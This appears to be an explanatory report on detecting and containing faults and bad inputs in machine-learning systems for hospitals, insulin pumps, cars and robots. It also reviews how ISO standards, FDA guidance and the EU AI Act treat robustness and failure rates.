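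Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026) used only the retraining method in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*. They predicted deaths in hospital among 10,000 emergency patients from measurements taken in the first hour, and retrained several models after each removal. The table gives the results for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees.

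| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All vital signs | 0.750 |
| Without respiratory rate | 0.586 |
| Without systolic blood pressure | 0.588 |
| Without temperature | 0.591 |
| Without oxygen saturation | 0.598 |
| Without heart rate | 0.599 |
| Respiratory rate only | 0.602 |

The table only weakly supports Solaiman and colleagues' conclusions that respiratory and oxygen measurements matter most and that the models degrade gracefully. When one of the five vital signs was removed, AUROC differed by at most 0.013 depending on which one it was, about as much as the results varied between random splits of the data. Removing any one vital sign lowered AUROC by at least 0.15, yet respiratory rate alone did slightly better than any set of four.

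One possible explanation is that the first row includes the patient's level of consciousness and whether the patient was receiving extra oxygen, as well as vital signs. If the researchers left these two inputs out of all the other rows, most of the drop would come from losing them rather than a vital sign. Removing one vital sign while keeping everything else would show whether this is the case.

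The order of importance also changed with the outcome being predicted. When the researchers predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, removing blood pressure lowered average precision the most, from 0.719 to 0.678, and removing oxygen saturation lowered it the least.

About 6% of the patients had no recorded heart rate, and a similar share lacked each of the other vital signs. Retraining is the right test for a clinic deciding which device to buy. When a nurse's oxygen probe has just failed, the relevant test is to delete the oxygen reading from complete records, fill the gap as the installed software would, and count how many patients' alerts change.

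## Can a system detect or contain its own faults?

When an oxygen probe fails during use, the installed software can compensate only if it detects that the reading is missing or wrong. A simple timer can easily detect faults that stop the workload, as most failures did in the proton-beam tests by Memon and colleagues. Other faults leave everything looking normal, as did most of the silent corruption that Lei and colleagues found in data centres.

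### Checking the inputs

The simplest protection is a plausibility check, which compares each reading with fixed limits. Suppose software accepts glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL, provided they differ by no more than 20 from the reading five minutes earlier. If a fault suddenly adds 64 to a reading of 120, the result passes the range check but fails the rate-of-change check. If a sensor drifts upwards by 5 at every reading, its readings pass both checks and are 60 too high after an hour.

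Detecting slow drift usually takes a second sensor. Two sensors can show that something is wrong, and a third can show which one to distrust, as long as the sensors don't share the same fault.

A system can check two sensors against each other, but the limit for disagreement is hard to choose. Suppose two glucose sensors have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 14 mg/dL. If the alarm sounds whenever they differ by more than 42 mg/dL (three standard deviations), 0.27% of comparisons will cause a false alarm. With a reading every five minutes, that means about five false alarms a week, probably far more than the number of real faults. A limit of 57 mg/dL would cause only about one every two months, but the check would then detect only larger errors.

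A system that detects a bad input must also choose how to respond. When Suh and colleagues' software replaced a black wrist-camera image during a grasp, the robot failed more often than it did with the black image left in place.

### Timers and spare copies

A watchdog timer raises an alarm if an answer arrives unusually late or early. It needs almost no computing, but engineers have to adjust it for each type of hardware. It would have missed the 39 wrong "bird" answers on the irradiated circuit board because they arrived at the normal pace.

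Redundant copies can reveal errors that don't affect timing. *NAPER* (2025) describes a system that runs several models side by side and can repair any number of flipped bits in their stored weights, as long as the flips affect only one model in each layer. The system doesn't handle errors in logic circuits, program code or temporary results. Copying the circuit itself, as Brown did with an object detector, handles some of these errors but requires much more hardware.

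### Clipping extreme values

Range clipping limits the damage from a wrong number inside a network. A method called Ranger runs the network on a sample of its training data and records the largest value that each activation layer produces. When the network is later in use, Ranger reduces any larger value to that maximum. If the maximum is 6 and a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, the next calculation receives 6 instead.

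Developers can get a similar effect by replacing ReLU, which has no upper limit, with an activation function that has one. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that after flips of the highest exponent bit in a stored parameter, the mean error rate was 35.5% with ReLU, and 17.9% and 15.0% with two bounded functions.

Most of the remaining errors came from parameters with a magnitude between 1 and 2, which made up 14.5% and 11.4% of all parameters in the two bounded networks. In these parameters, the flip produces an invalid value ("not a number") instead of a huge one, and every later calculation that uses it is also invalid. An upper limit cannot correct an invalid value, but software can easily test for one, so combining the limit with this test might work much better than either alone.

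Clipping cannot correct errors that stay within the normal range. In the small pedestrian detector described earlier, every flip that hid the pedestrian made the value smaller or negative, so the detector would still have missed the pedestrian if values had been clipped to a normal range of 0 to 1. Clipping also adds little protection to networks that use 8-bit integers, because the format already limits each layer to roughly its normal range. Ranger's limits matched the format's own in 91% of the activation layers tested in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

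### Running the vulnerable layers twice

Selective duplication repeats only the calculations where a fault is most likely to change a decision, then compares the results. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites evidence that layers near a network's input are more sensitive to wrong weights than later ones. Suppose one layer does 5% of a network's calculations but accounts for 40% of the faults that change a decision. Running that layer twice would add about 5% to the computing and could reveal up to 40% of all decision-changing faults.

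The share of faults that a system can catch by running a calculation twice and comparing the results depends on the kind of fault. A brief error is unlikely to occur twice in the same place, so the two results will differ. But if a stored weight has changed and both runs read it, they will produce the same wrong result. The same can happen when both runs use a permanently damaged circuit.

The choice of which layers to protect also depends on a ranking, which can miss weights where faults are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues searched the 100 top-ranked weights in Openpilot's network. Protecting those weights would block every dangerous fault they found, but nobody knows how many more there are in the rest of the network.

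Tests with simulated bit flips may also overstate how well any of these protections work. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) explains that such tests cannot reproduce faults in a real chip's control hardware, such as a flip in the counter that tracks which instruction comes next. Repeating a layer or clipping its output may not help if the chip is running the wrong instructions.

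### Nine ways to refuse an answer

A fail-controlled classifier can refuse to answer a case. The aim is to turn wrong answers into refusals, which the rest of the system can handle more easily. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine designs, expanding on five from an earlier paper of the same name by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues.

| Design | When it refuses | Main drawback |
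|---|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | its built-in measure of trust is too low | standard software rarely includes such a measure |
| Watchdog timer | the answer comes too late or too early | catches few kinds of error |
| Input processor | the input looks damaged or unfamiliar | may refuse inputs that the classifier could handle |
| Output processor | the classifier's confidence is too low | confidence can be misleading |
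| Safety wrapper | any check before, during or after classification fails | refuses often |
| Recovery blocks | several classifiers, tried in turn, all lack confidence | slow if many of them refuse |
| Voting | too few classifiers agree | runs every classifier on every case |
| Weighted voting | too few agree, with some votes counting more | needs well-chosen weights |
| Stacking | another classifier, trained on the others' answers and refusals, decides to | adds a second step that has to wait for the first |

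Khokhar and colleagues tested all of these except the self-checking classifier and the watchdog timer. To imitate unexpected conditions, they included kinds of attack, error or breakdown that were absent from the main classifier's training data. The table shows the results, in percent of cases, of putting a safety wrapper around a random forest.

| Task | Wrong without wrapper | Wrong with wrapper | Refused | Share of refusals that were real errors |
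|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks in network traffic | 12.3 | 2.5 | 22.3 | 43.9 |
| Detecting errors in a computer system | 6.2 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 52.3 |
| Detecting leaks on a metro train | 12.6 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 99.2 |

Out of 1,000 network cases, the wrapper prevented 98 wrong answers but also withheld 125 correct ones. It therefore refused 223 times in total, which reduces total harm only if a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a refusal. On the metro data, a wrong answer need only be about as bad as a refusal for the wrapper to reduce harm.

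The metro result is almost ideal because nearly all the errors had one cause, oil leaks, which were absent from the random forest's training data. Oil leaks made up about 12% of the test cases, and the wrapper rejected practically all of them. Real systems may do worse. The program that checked the inputs was a type of classifier that normally learns from examples of both acceptable and unacceptable data. If its training data included oil leaks, they were new only to the random forest, and the result is little evidence of how the wrapper would handle a breakdown that nobody has recorded.

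Voting left the fewest wrong answers. Stacking was the only design that increased the number of correct answers, because the final classifier could learn that a refusal by the other classifiers usually meant an abnormal case. This works only when the choice is between normal and abnormal, since a refusal from a traffic-sign classifier, for example, doesn't indicate which sign it is.

### Confident answers from bad data

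A system that refuses to decide only when its model has low confidence can miss corrupted inputs, because they can make the model more confident. Many models become more certain as a case moves away from the boundary between two classes, and a wrong value can move a case far from that boundary.

Suppose a model calculates the probability of sepsis as

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 0.8 × (lactate − 4)

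The model gives a healthy patient with a lactate of 1.0 a probability of 8%. After the unit mix-up described earlier, it receives 9.0 and calculates 98%. A rule that rejects answers with less than 80% confidence would accept this wrong answer.

Khokhar and colleagues used the same 80% rule with a random forest. The forest refused between 0% and 4% of the unfamiliar cases in the three tasks above, while a check on the inputs refused 82% to 100% of them. Each tree tests only whether a value lies above or below limits it learned in training. It treats an absurdly high value like an ordinary high one, so the trees can all agree on a wrong answer. A single decision tree gave every answer in these tests with 100% confidence, so the rule did not help there either.

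The threshold also doesn't transfer from one model to another. On the network data, the 80% rule rejected 0.1% of cases with the random forest and 62.1% with logistic regression.

Confidence was more useful for images. Averaged over three sets of pictures, the 80% confidence rule left one neural network with 5.1% wrong answers and 32.7% refusals, compared with 18.1% and 3.2% for an input check. Many of the errors probably involved pictures that were hard to classify, where low confidence is a sensible warning. But on pictures of flowers, only about 30% of the refused answers were wrong.

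The image results for the input check are hard to reconcile. The check reportedly refused 83% to 99% of the altered pictures, which made up about a fifth of the test set, but only 3.2% of all pictures. Both results can be true only if they come from different test pictures. Khokhar and colleagues regard producing reliable confidence estimates on unfamiliar data as an unsolved problem.

### False alarms that stopped insulin

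A fault detector that can shut a machine down can injure people if it raises a false alarm. Insulin pumps check for blockages because a blocked tube leaves the patient without insulin. Some Tandem Mobi pumps raised a blockage alarm when nothing was blocking the flow. They then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, so the false alarm caused the same interruption as a real blockage.

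The FDA published a recall notice on 25 November 2026, according to Ticong. Newsroom America's summary of the notice says that 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths had been reported by 28 October. Repeated false alarms can raise blood glucose enough to put a patient in hospital if nobody responds promptly. Neither account describes the alarm as AI, but an AI detector that could stop treatment would carry the same risk. The injury count alone is not enough to judge whether the alarm does more harm than good, because it excludes injuries that correct alarms prevented.

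An earlier recall of the same pump involved a false alarm about a much less important part, the small motor that makes the pump vibrate during alerts. The software checks the electric current through this motor, and according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, some versions could wrongly detect a fault. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and lost contact with the glucose sensor and the phone app. MedTech Dive puts the number of affected pumps at more than 17,700, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025.

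The vibration motor doesn't deliver insulin, and the pump can also warn its user by sound, so continuing delivery while sounding an alarm would probably have been safer for most users than stopping. The argument for stopping is that a user who misses a warning may be in danger.

### When it is safe to stop

Whether a refusal or shutdown is safe depends on what happens when the system does nothing. Khokhar and colleagues give railways as a favourable case. Railway components exchange messages in regular cycles, and if one sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and stops it. A stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its systems have to keep working even when one of them refuses to give an answer.

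A car's traffic-sign classifier can refuse to classify some images of a sign, as long as it recognises the sign in another image in time. If it refuses 30% of images independently, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But if mud covers the lens, it may refuse all ten. If a pedestrian detector refuses an image, the car could brake as in an emergency, which protects a pedestrian but risks a rear-end collision.

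Withholding an unreliable prediction is useful in a hospital only if staff can see that it was withheld. If a sepsis program just shows no alert, the nurse cannot tell a withheld prediction from a low-risk result. Staff also need time to assess the affected patients themselves, who might make up a fifth of the program's cases.

An insulin pump can do harm by stopping or by continuing to adjust doses automatically with poor information. An FDA recall record describes a software defect that could cause Tandem pumps to estimate the glucose trend incorrectly after the sensor lost its connection, if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. A safer fallback is often to turn off automatic adjustments and continue with a preset background dose. This dose may not suit the patient's needs at that moment, but it keeps some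 insulin flowing and doesn't depend on the faulty data.

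## What evidence do standards and regulators require?

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 sets numerical limits on random hardware failures. But neither it nor the main American and European rules on AI limit how often a noisy or missing input may change a decision. Manufacturers mostly choose their own tests for this and have to justify their choice.

### Three standards for cars

ISO standards are not laws, but carmakers use them to argue that a design is safe. Three of them divide up the subject.

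| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | a defective image chip adds noise to the picture |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | hazards that arise with nothing malfunctioning, because the design or its performance isn't good enough | a healthy camera gives a noisy picture at night |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | the safety of AI components, whatever causes their errors | a pedestrian detector has to tolerate a stated amount of noise |

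Suppose camera noise makes a pedestrian detector miss someone. The detector is running as designed, so under ISO 26262 it has no malfunction. If a defective camera causes the noise, ISO 26262 covers the camera. But the standard does not cover how well a system performs when it works as intended, so it provides no measure of how much noise the detector can tolerate. If darkness causes the same noise, ISO 21448 applies. Engineers using that standard look for driving conditions that trigger mistakes, but if they test with new cameras, they will not see the noise that a failing camera produces.

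An ageing camera may get noisier every year and still meet its specification, so it may not count as faulty under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 can be read to cover foreseeable ageing, so the gap is partly organisational. The noise can go unaddressed when a company assigns the two standards to separate teams and each assumes the other has dealt with it.

The camera and detector teams could close this gap by agreeing on a noise limit. The camera team would show that the car detects any noise above the limit, and the detector team would show that the detector still finds pedestrians at every level below it. ISO/PAS 8800 is a natural place for this requirement because it covers model weaknesses, development mistakes and random hardware faults together. It also calls for evidence about the training and test data, and for a structured argument that the component is safe enough. It sets no general accuracy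 limit. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

### Failure-rate targets and fault injection

ISO 26262 gives each hazard a level from A to D, based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. Higher levels have stricter targets for random hardware faults.

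| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (recommended) | below 10^−7 | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 10^−7 | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10^−8 | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is

1 − (rate of faults that are dangerous on their own and escape protection) / (rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware)

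The remaining faults are dangerous only in combination with another fault. The latent-fault metric is the share of them that don't stay hidden until the second fault occurs.

For example, a chip might have 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which its protective mechanisms leave five dangerous. Its failure rate is then 5 × 10^−9 per hour and its single-point metric is 99.5%, so it meets both targets for level D. At the limit of 10^−8 per hour, a fleet of a million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would still have up to four failures a year.

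Engineers can count harmless faults as safe, so these calculations depend on how many errors a neural network masks. Suppose 1,000 bit flips per billion hours reach a network that has no other protection, and tests suggest that it masks 98% of them. If every wrong output is dangerous, the remaining 20 are twice the limit for level D. If the tests underestimated the unmasked flips by the same factor as the single-bit tests of YOLOv3 (8.66), the true figure would be about 173.

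ISO 26262 highly recommends fault injection during hardware and system integration at automotive safety integrity levels C and D, and recommends it at A and B. Engineers use it there mainly to check that protective mechanisms respond. For example, they might flip a bit in memory and confirm that the hardware corrects it. Fault injection can also help them estimate how many faults are harmless. Neither use shows how well a neural network running without faults handles degraded images.

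### Can a learned model have a failure rate?

The main objection to giving a learned model a failure rate is that its mistakes are not random like the failures of a worn-out part. ISO 26262 sets failure-rate targets only for random hardware faults. It treats software bugs as systematic faults, which developers control with design rules, reviews and tests. A trained network's mistakes are more like software bugs, because the same image leads to the same mistake in every car that runs the network. The number of mistakes per hour depends on how often difficult images occur, so a rate measured in Arizona may be wrong in Norway.

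Those who extend the methods reply that a probability can describe how often the difficult inputs occur, provided that engineers state the operating conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, for example, studies an aircraft's emergency braking system and puts the mistakes of its learned component into a fault tree alongside hardware failures. For a pedestrian detector with a separate backup, the calculation might be

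dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × q × b

where q is the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian for long enough to matter, and b is the probability that the backup then misses the same pedestrian. With two encounters an hour, b = 0.01 and a borrowed limit of 10^−8 per hour, q can be at most 5 × 10^−7. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6 million independent encounters without a miss.

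Mud on the lens can spoil every frame, as it could for the traffic-sign classifier, so multiplying the miss rates of single frames would underestimate q. If mud spoils every frame in one encounter out of 10,000, q is at least 10^−4, or 200 times the limit. If the backup uses the same camera, b is close to 1 in those encounters.

The extended methods help engineers work out how good a detector has to be and which events contribute most to the risk. They are much weaker as proof that a detector is good enough, because that depends on rare conditions for which there is little data, so the objection seems right on this point. Failure rates suit bit flips in the chip better because particle strikes are random, but whether a flip is dangerous still depends on the neural network and the surrounding traffic.

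### What the FDA asks about bad inputs

The FDA published a draft of its main guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It made finishing the guidance a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, but the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top tier for the following 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). The recommendations will not be binding even when final, but a manufacturer that ignores them has to convince reviewers in some other way.

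The draft asks manufacturers for several kinds of evidence about faults and poor inputs:

- an assessment of hazards in both normal and fault conditions, including user error
- a description of any check that rejects poor inputs
- a justification that the test data handle missing values in the same way as the finished device
- an assessment of how the model copes with reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk warrants it
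- instructions for making sure that a hospital's data are compatible with the device

The FDA's request about missing values matches the conclusion Tsvetanova and colleagues drew from their simulations. It would discourage a company from testing a sepsis model on carefully imputed records and then selling software that fills gaps with the mean. The request about compatible data addresses faults like the mix-up of lactate units. The FDA's example is a field labelled "sex", which may hold sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in another.

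The draft also warns that input checks that discard poor-quality cases may remove the hardest ones. Suppose a program is right in 95% of 900 clear cases and 60% of 100 blurred ones. Its accuracy over all 1,000 cases is 91.5%, but if it rejects the blurred ones, its reported accuracy is 95%.

One recommendation, that the label explain how lost inputs affect performance, applies only to devices that may fail to produce an output when inputs are lost. A sepsis model that fills in every missing value always produces an output, so its manufacturer could argue that the recommendation does not apply, even though a missing test can change who gets an alert. A more general request to list all known limitations might still cover this effect.

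The draft suggests performance measures including AUROC, sensitivity (the share of real cases the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), all with confidence intervals. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the label should give the performance at different settings. The draft does not suggest counting decision flips, and it sets no limit on how much accuracy a device may lose when inputs are poor.

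The FDA has finalized its guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically from sensor readings. The guidance covers design, laboratory and animal testing, and labelling. According to the consultancy RegDesk, it defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A glucose reading that is wrong but plausible may never trigger that mode, so evidence that the fallback works is of little use in judging how the device handles undetected faults.

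Evidence about faults can also go out of date when a manufacturer changes the model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also final, covers plans that let manufacturers get future changes approved in advance. A retrained model may respond differently to a missing input, so it would make sense for such a plan to include repeating the fault tests. Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks.

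The law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. This monitoring and reporting reveals many of the problems that lead to recalls. But the reports arrive only after a device is in use, and they miss faults that nobody notices.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Manufacturers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, under Article 13, the robustness that users can expect and the known circumstances that may reduce it.

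Article 15 contains no failure rate, list of faults or test method. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. "As resilient as possible" is hard to test because a third camera nearly always makes a car a little more resilient, and the article does not state when a manufacturer may stop adding cameras. Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, but they are late.

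That delay is one reason Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. The article was due to take effect in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set new dates.

| AI system | Example | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
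| High-risk products in Section A of Annex I | medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | industrial robots | through separate rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | self-driving cars | only through future vehicle rules, with no fixed date |

Older systems get a further exemption. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a medical device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit parts of the Act, including Article 15, for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

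### Robots with learned controllers

The European Union moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect Article 15 of the Act. The change covers both AI used as a safety component of a machine and machines that are themselves high-risk AI systems. A safety component now includes any part whose failure endangers people, so a neural network that moves a robot arm could qualify even if its only purpose is to pack boxes.

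Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and record data on safety-related decisions. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

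EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, notes that there are no harmonised standards for AI under this regulation yet, but that the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full. Until there are, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act, once these are available.

A controller like π0.5 would have trouble meeting the requirement on faults on its own, since a frozen camera image made it push joints past their speed limits in simulation. A manufacturer could put a conventional controller between the network and the motors to enforce limits on speed, force and position. The manufacturer would then have to prove that this much simpler controller works when the network's commands are wrong, which existing methods can do.
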